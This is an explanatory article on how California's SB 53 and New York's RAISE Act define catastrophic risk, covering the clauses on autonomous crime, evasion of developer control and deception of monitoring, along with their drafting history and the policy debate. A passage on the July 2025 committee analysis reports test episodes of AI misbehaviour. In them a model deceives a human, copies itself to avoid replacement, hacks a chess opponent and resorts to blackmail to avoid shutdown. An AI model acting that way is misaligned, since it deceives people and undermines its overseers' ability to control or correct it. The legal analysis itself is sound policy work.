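# How California and New York law define AI models that act autonomously or evade control

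## What the two laws say and what follows from it

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that will take effect, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes most of its terms from the California law. Both are disclosure laws that require developers to publish how they manage the most serious dangers from their models and to report certain incidents to the state. They are the first two US state laws to include loss of control over an AI model in a legal definition.

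California and New York use the same wording in two clauses on AI models that act autonomously or evade control. The autonomous-crime clause covers a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The evasion clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". California's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI legislation, and New York's in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

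Each clause is one part of a longer definition of "catastrophic risk", and nearly every duty in the two laws depends on that term. A model could do exactly what one of the clauses describes without that alone creating a duty for anyone.

### The definition, part by part

A catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk". Because a risk is something that might happen, a developer has to consider it before any harm occurs. Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material", so a court would probably start with how other areas of American law have long used those words.

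The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must also contribute materially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Both laws define "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, so the word "deployment" alone would not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. "Use" covers those models, "development" covers models still in training, and "storage" covers models kept on a server, where someone might steal them.

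The harm must also meet a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The harm must arise from a single incident, so many small incidents cannot be added together to reach the threshold.

Finally, the incident has to involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

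- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Weapons assistance is a danger from people who misuse a model. Autonomous crime and evasion concern what the model itself does.

Both laws exclude three sources of risk. The first is information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, which matters mostly for weapons. The second is lawful federal government activity. This could matter a good deal for the autonomous-crime clause, because it would exclude lawful military and intelligence operations. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already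 requires a material contribution.

The definition therefore requires both the harm and the conduct. If a model copies itself to an outside server and does nothing further, it has arguably evaded control, but no catastrophic harm has occurred because nobody has died and no property has been lost. The developer might still have to consider whether the episode makes such harm foreseeable. If a model under close human supervision makes an error in a hospital's dosing system and 60 patients die, the harm is above the threshold, but the case also falls outside the definition because the model did none of the three listed things.

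Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, correctly describes the test as harm from a single incident that involves one of the three kinds of conduct. Some other published summaries get this wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from a technology-policy think tank, lists the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items joined by "or", so a model that evaded its developer's control but hurt nobody would count. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another law firm's client alert, keeps the harm requirement but introduces the conduct with the words "includes scenarios such as". That turns a closed list into a set of examples, and the hospital error would then qualify. Both mistakes are understandable, since New York's version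 puts the whole test in one sentence of about 130 words.

A second defined term, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
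- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (the deception clause).

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

### Which companies and models the laws reach

A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Cooley points out could push a model over the threshold even if the original training run stayed below it.

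A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Businesses that only use, host or license another company's model, or build products on top of it, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So if a retailer runs a shopping agent on another company's model and the agent starts stealing, any duties under these laws fall on the company that trained the model. The retailer is only the "user" whose control the model might evade.

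New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. California's law has no such exemptions and no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state law does not apply beyond the state's borders.

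### The duties that depend on the definition

The heaviest duty falls on large frontier developers alone. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds by which the company judges whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies;
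- its use of outside assessors;
- its security for unreleased weights.

The tenth topic comes closest to the evasion clause. The company must explain how it handles risk from its internal use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

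The laws leave each company to decide, at least at first, what would count in practice as evading control or as having no meaningful oversight. The company must then follow the definitions it chose.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can serve as these reports.

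Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. This requirement matters more for the definition's evasion clause than for its weapons clause, because a model can evade its developer's control even if no outside customer has ever used it.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Each report must include the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. To give those reasons, the developer has to interpret the statute and decide whether a model "evaded control" or merely malfunctioned before any official sees the facts. Members of the public may also file reports, but outsiders will seldom know enough about a company's internal systems to do so.

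No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Of the two laws, only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it forbids retaliation against them for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The whistleblower chapter has its own copy of the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier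 model", so an employee of a frontier developer can also report concerns about one of its smaller models. The original RAISE text protected whistleblowers too, but the March 2026 amendment removed those protections.

### No ban, and no liability for the harm

Both laws penalize a large developer for only four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. They don't punish the model, which cannot legally be punished. Neither law forbids a developer to build or release a model that might commit crimes or evade control, or makes the developer pay for the damage if it does.

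If an unsupervised model stole $2 billion, its developer could be fined under either law for failing to report the theft, but not for the theft itself. In California, the fine for that violation could not exceed $1 million. The victims would have to rely on ordinary law, which both statutes preserve by making their own duties cumulative with any others. New York's amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, also rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the act and still lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

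A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and must not mislead the public, but the main penalty section in each state's law covers only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no product on sale could therefore have these duties without being subject to those penalties.

The first text of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly independent audits. Cooley records that the amendment dropped both. At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a further bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, which has not become law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would bring in state-licensed examiners, allow officials to limit the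 computing power a developer uses, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity.

### Where the two states differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | Same wording | Same wording |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
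| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The two reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. If a model hides what it is doing, evidence may build up in the logs for weeks before anyone is sure. New York's reasonable-belief standard could then affect the reporting date more than its shorter deadline does.

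The two laws also have smaller differences in wording, in provisions that lawyers usually treat as the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical. They cover the same topics, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Under California law, a developer can send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months if it sets another reasonable schedule and notifies the state in writing. Under New York law, the office has to agree to the new schedule.

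California's reports go to an online portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The New York office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It opened registration for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement that identifies its major owners and contact persons. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit that will lead enforcement of the act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee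 AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

The public will see little of how these offices interpret the clauses, because both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The offices will instead release annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

DIGIT can also write regulations to implement the act, and could use that power to define "meaningful" oversight. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that of "catastrophic risk". The legislature or the courts would therefore have to clarify the two clauses in California, unless the federal government displaces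 the state laws first. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that both laws could be prime targets of President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation.

A court that had to interpret the evasion clause would find more guidance in California's law. In its findings, the statements of purpose at the head of the act, the California legislature warns of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" as examples. New York's parallel finding is almost the same sentence but ends at "catastrophic risks", without examples. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, an instruction missing from New York's operative sections. Over time, courts in the two states could interpret identical words somewhat differently.

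## How the wording was arrived at

The two clauses took their present form by September 5, 2025, when California legislators amended SB 53 for the last time. Most of the wording is older. Some of it comes from SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and some matches the first RAISE text, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The autonomous-crime clause became much narrower across drafts, while the evasion clause barely changed in wording. The reporting rules changed most, since the early versions required developers to report dangerous behavior before it hurt anyone and the final version mostly does not.

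| | SB 1047, August 2024 | First RAISE text, June 2025 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53, September 5, 2025 (New York's wording since March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of oversight | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "No meaningful" intervention | "Limited" intervention | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Crimes covered | Any Penal Code crime with the mental element below, or soliciting or aiding one | The same, under New York's penal law | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
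| Mental element | Crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only if a crime of the kind above | Conducting or assisting in one | Only with no meaningful oversight |
| Evasion of control | Only as "escape" of model weights | Something to test for | One of four "dangerous capabilities" | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
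| Actual harm needed for a report? | No | No | For some incidents | Yes, except for deception |

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, but SB 1047 was far more demanding. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely, under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which in most cases meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

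The autonomous-crime clause derives directly from one kind of critical harm, in which a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a person had done it. The crime had to be one in California's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting such a crime, or helping someone else commit it, also counted. Intent, recklessness and gross negligence are states of mind that prosecutors must prove, so the requirement excluded offenses that a person can commit without being at fault. On its face, it limited which crimes counted and did not require anyone to show that the model itself had a state of mind.

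*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft of the bill that covered a model "autonomously engaging" in conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". By August, legislators had dropped the mental-state condition, extended the covered crimes from serious or violent felonies to most of the Penal Code, and replaced "autonomously" with a reference to "limited" oversight. No later version has addressed as directly how to treat the missing mental state.

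SB 1047 dealt with loss of control through its shutdown requirement and a list of reportable incidents, but had no evasion clause. The first incident listed was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Others included the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The bill required developers to report an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

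Newsom vetoed the bill after 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition, by the San Francisco Public Press's count. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the same Assembly committee's July analysis of the successor bill, quotes his veto message at length. Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by cost and size, although smaller specialized models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, even outside high-risk settings, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. None of these objections concerned the wording on autonomous crime, and New York's legislators were the first to reuse it.

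### New York's first text

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the first RAISE text, which appears in full in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They kept the term "critical harm" but set its minimum at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model's criminal conduct. For criminal conduct, they copied SB 1047's wording on intent, recklessness and gross negligence almost word for word, replacing California's Penal Code with New York's penal law.

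SB 1047 had required only that human involvement be limited. The later wording made an important change by requiring that the model act "with no meaningful human intervention". If a person approves a model's plan in general terms and then leaves the model to carry it out, the intervention is limited, but a court might well find it meaningful.

The sponsors also limited developers' responsibility for what other people did. Harm caused by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

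This text also contains the words of the evasion clause, but in a different place. It required a developer to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. Evasion was not itself one of the ways that harm could qualify as critical. If a model had escaped its developer and accidentally caused a disaster, without doing anything that would be a crime of the required kind, the disaster would have fallen outside the definition.

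The list of "safety incidents" closely followed SB 1047, with the same four categories. The first was a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, which qualified if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bill Richling, a spokesman for Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm.

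### SB 53 in July 2025

SB 53 started as a much smaller bill. In March 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have protected whistleblowers who reported "critical risks" from AI models and provided for a public computing cluster. Following the veto, Newsom had convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener rewrote the bill on July 8, three weeks after the group published its final report.

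The group did not endorse any bill, but it gave Wiener reasons to mention loss of control. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he quoted the group's finding that evidence for such concerns had grown since March. The group had also warned that capable systems might use deception, including by "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase appeared in the July bill's section on internal use of models and is still in both states' laws.

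The July version relied on a separate term, "dangerous capability", which meant a model's capacity to do any of four things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit what would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

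At that point, a catastrophic risk meant a risk of mass harm "involving a dangerous capability". The drafters no longer mentioned the mental state a crime requires, because they now identified crimes and classes of crime by name instead.

In its July analysis, the committee's staff explained why they thought the list belonged in the bill. Frontier models could operate with little or no human prompting, they wrote, and so could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. As evidence that some models had "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight" they gave four episodes from tests:

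- GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision;
- a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer intended for its successor;
- models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponents;
- Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

The staff softened the last example in September, writing that the model had "indicated an intent" to blackmail an engineer. The examples show that the staff understood evasion loosely. Only the second looks much like a model escaping from its developer. In the first, a model deceives an outsider, and in the third, a model cheats at a game.

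On July 16 the committee, chaired by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, amended the bill to add murder and assault to the named crimes and lower the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Bauer-Kahan had challenged the higher figure at a hearing, asking Wiener where he got it. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, later told the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number."

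Two of the committee's other additions concerned loss of control. Large developers would have had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, a weaker form of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. They would also have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one of their own thresholds for a dangerous capability. Test results alone would have required a report if they showed for the first time that a model could evade the company's control, by the company's own measure. The committee got the idea from Google and OpenAI, which had already published statements about how near their models were to such thresholds.

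### The September amendments

FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. At a hearing on September 11, Wiener said he had worked on the floor amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the final round came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had joined the discussions. He said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, an industry trade group. Wiener's office was unable to answer the reporter's question about who had requested individual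 edits.

The best remaining evidence comes from comparing what opponents asked for in July with what the bill contained in September. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for the September 11 hearing, the committee's staff introduced their list of the changes with the words "To address opposition concerns".

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other trade groups had written the most detailed objections. They complained that the bill used three overlapping terms, "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability", and called this "confusing and overly complex". By September "dangerous capability" was no longer a separate term, and its contents had moved into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text, as the committee had amended it, would have required a large developer to set thresholds for a model's capacity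 to evade control and publish whether the model had reached them. The September definition covers evasion only as a possible cause of mass harm.

CalChamber's letter also singled out the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", because existing software could do such things. Both phrases were removed. A cyberattack now counts under the autonomous-crime clause only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal gang directs a model through every stage of an attack on a power grid, the clause does not apply, however great the damage. SB 1047 and the July text would both have covered that attack. Wiener may not have had the narrower scope in mind. When a legislator asked him on September 11 for the worst scenarios, he mentioned models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system", which describes a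 model helping a human attacker.

The new phrase about oversight combines SB 1047's "oversight, intervention, or supervision" with "no meaningful" from the first RAISE text. The resulting test is narrower than either bill's. If an engineer watched the logs, understood that a model was stealing money and did nothing, the first RAISE text would probably have covered the theft because no human intervened. Under the new wording, the developer could argue that the engineer's watching was meaningful oversight and that the clause does not apply. Committee staff still wrote "limited human intervention" in the July 16 amendments, so the change came after that date. Their September analysis does not explain it beyond a general remark about "narrowing and refining various definitions".

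The list of crimes also became shorter. Earlier wording covered serious and violent felonies, which California's Penal Code defines by long lists that include arson and kidnapping. By September only murder, assault, extortion and theft remained. CalChamber had wanted blackmail and "theft by deception" removed too, but legislators kept extortion and only changed "theft by deception" to "theft by false pretense".

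CalChamber had more success with exclusions. In a letter, it had asked the legislature to exclude publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", probably a slip for "federal operations". The law now has three corresponding exclusions. SB 1047 had already excluded publicly accessible information and harm from combined software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but its definition had no exclusion for lawful federal activity.

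The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, objected to the evasion clause. It called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and complained that the bill had no technical criteria for it. Its letter addressed a provision that required developers to describe publicly how they tested for evasion. By September, legislators had removed that provision, along with the duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its models down. They kept the evasion clause in the definition, changing "large developer" to "frontier developer" but adding no technical criteria.

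The changes to incident reporting had more practical effect than any of these. The staff said the changes limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The July version would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the September version requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilization, told the San Francisco Public Press that the removal of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" and could itself be a sign that a company had lost control of a model.

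The legislators similarly narrowed the reporting of loss of control. The July text required a report if loss of control caused death, injury or damage to money or property, and the September text left out money and property. The legislators also limited the deception clause to cases that show materially increased catastrophic risk, and removed the requirement that developers report when a model first reached a dangerous threshold.

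Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment without deceiving its developer and takes $10 million from a bank. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE text, the developer would very probably have had to report it as autonomous behavior that nobody had requested. Under the July version of SB 53, it would have counted as a loss of control that damaged property. Under the law as enacted, the developer would have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt, the loss is far below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer.

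The staff's September analysis repeated a sentence from July saying that California's SB 53 and New York's bill defined critical incidents in similar ways. This was roughly true in July, but by September SB 53 no longer covered most incidents without harm, which New York's bill still covered.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. The two clauses did not change again before Newsom signed the bill. Their wording matches the enacted text in Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm's summary.

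### New York adopts California's wording

Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. New York governors often make such agreements, and the follow-up bills are called chapter amendments. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to either replace the whole text with California's law or veto it before reaching a compromise with Bores.

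Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an initial stalemate, in which Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and the legislature could not accept how much it weakened the bill. Legislative leaders eventually got the proposal strengthened somewhat. They kept parts of their own bill, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline, but accepted California's text for the two clauses.

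In some ways the exchange made New York's definition broader. Evasion moved from the list of things to test for into the definition, which now covers a model that escapes and causes mass harm by accident. The casualty threshold fell from 100 or more people to more than 50, and the definition now mentions cyberattacks separately. In other ways the definition became narrower. It dropped nearly all of the crimes in New York's penal law, keeping four kinds, and also dropped the provision on soliciting or aiding a crime.

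Hochul's complaint about specificity explains only part of this. Four named crimes are more specific than a reference to the whole penal law, but the evasion clause repeats words from the text it replaced and is no more specific, even though more now depends on them.

New York also changed its test for human involvement, which is easy to miss in summaries of the amended act. The law firm Davis Polk, for example, paraphrases the clause as conduct "without meaningful human intervention", which is close to the wording New York repealed. The paraphrase leaves out "oversight" and "supervision", the two words that might exclude a model from the definition if a person was watching it but did not stop it.

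The amendment also replaced New York's list of safety incidents with California's four. The lists in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text had both begun with a model that acts autonomously other than at a user's request. Neither state's law now requires a developer to report an incident that consists only of that behavior.

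## Three views of what the clauses should do

The purpose of the two clauses determines whether that omission is a gap or a sensible limit. People who have argued about SB 53 fall into three broad groups. Some think a state should mainly collect information for now, and that a narrow definition suits that purpose. Others think a definition this narrow misses the events the state could learn the most from. The rest doubt that loss of control belongs in state law at all, either because nobody can yet measure it or because it concerns the whole country.

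Most of them were discussing California's SB 53 as a whole, not the wording of the clauses. Their arguments are still relevant to both states because the two share the same definition.

### Collecting evidence first

The case for a narrow definition begins with the thin evidence available to lawmakers. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the September hearing, borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers who act early may write rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in what models can do.

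One option is a law that mainly produces evidence, which Newsom's working group recommended after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls this approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to decide how to manage the risks but requires them to disclose what they do. Officials and the public can then check those disclosures using outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents.

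The group had two reasons for not writing detailed rules immediately. It considered the science of evaluating AI models immature and warned that early policy choices are hard to undo, citing the history of the internet. If a legislature had written a technical test for evasion of control in 2025, developers might still be following it long after researchers found a better one. The group therefore wanted lawmakers to be able to change legal thresholds, and even to replace the quantity that a threshold measures. Its report supports this general approach, but not the wording of the two clauses.

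It did advise lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee's staff presented the three kinds of conduct in the definition as a response to that advice, because each represented a capability that had previously required expert knowledge. This explanation fits weapons and hacking better than it fits evasion, since evading a developer's control of its model was never something a human expert could do.

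Defenders of the law can also say that it requires large developers to consider catastrophic risks before a disaster happens. Incident reports are separate and are meant for rare and serious events. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer files, which is a practical reason to limit the number. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, in September 2026 that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

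SB 53 is a disclosure law and doesn't tell companies how safe to be. Senator Wiener discussed it with two law scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that SB 1047 was a liability law and that it "didn't fly". Under SB 53, a company may decide to have no safety policy, but it has to admit this in public. Wiener expected the likely backlash to deter all or nearly all of the large laboratories from going without one.

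Anthropic made a related argument in its letter supporting the bill, which the committee's analysis reprints. As models become more powerful, companies may be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A legal duty to disclose reduces that temptation because competitors have the same duty. Anthropic preferred this to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. By its own account, it already followed the practices that SB 53 would require, so the bill would burden it less than a company that did not.

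Support for starting with disclosure extends beyond the bill's backers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

When Newsom signed the bill, his office also said the law could change with the technology, listing "responsiveness" among its merits and citing the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Those recommendations do not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so any update to the two clauses is up to the legislature. The legislature may well take up the law again soon. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that members promised a "comprehensive" package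 of AI bills at an October 2026 hearing.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, is the fullest recent defense of the approach. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that generates evidence for later policy, but says the law should not be the "final chapter". It also says California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If too few events qualify for reporting, the law will produce little of the evidence it is meant to generate. The Carnegie report is not independent of the working group's report, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, also helped write the Carnegie report.

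### Catching the warnings

Critics who think SB 53 leaves out too much did not oppose the bill. Encode sponsored it, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's committee approved it twice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it a good first step.

They worry that reports will come too late to prevent harm. A model capable of evading its developer's control and causing a disaster may well have slipped past some safeguard before, without hurting anyone. Those earlier episodes are the most useful ones to know about, because the developer can still fix the problem and officials can ask whether other companies have it too. Neither state law requires developers to report evasion alone, so the state may not learn about the problem until people have died.

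These critics can cite the same documents as the law's defenders. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His working group said that policymakers should draw on modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. When his office announced SB 53, it described a way to report "potential critical safety incidents", although three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm.

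The other main objection is that the law leaves too much to the developer's judgment. Explaining the bill in July 2025, Bauer-Kahan said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). ARI treated this as a defect in a November 2025 brief.

ARI pointed out that SB 53 allows a company to say it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that has made a stronger commitment can abandon it by publishing a new policy. The act also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already on the market.

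Developers have the same freedom under the evasion clause. A developer could set its threshold so that a model counts as evading control only when it copies itself to an outside computer. A model that disabled its own monitoring but didn't copy itself would then fall below the threshold. The developer would have to publish its threshold, and outsiders could criticize it, but no official would have to approve it.

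The law also provides no regular way to check whether companies keep their commitments. ARI expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. After legislators removed that requirement, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described enforcement as more "trust" than "verify". ARI quoted the working group's warning that transparency is not enough without independent checks on what the industry says. By this account, California adopted only the transparency half of the group's approach.

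Without audits, the state relies more on whistleblowers. In CalMatters' transcript of the September 2025 hearing, Bauer-Kahan argued that "nefarious actors" would not identify themselves and that well-meaning employees could alert the state to dangerous models. Wiener told the podcast that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, while SB 53 also protects those who report something dangerous but legal.

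Late amendments removed contractors from the protection. The committee's staff noted that this would exclude outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), who are among the people most likely to see a model evade its controls. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the protection. If an employee reports a danger rather than a violation of the act, having seen a model escape supervision may not be enough without some reason to connect the episode to possible mass harm.

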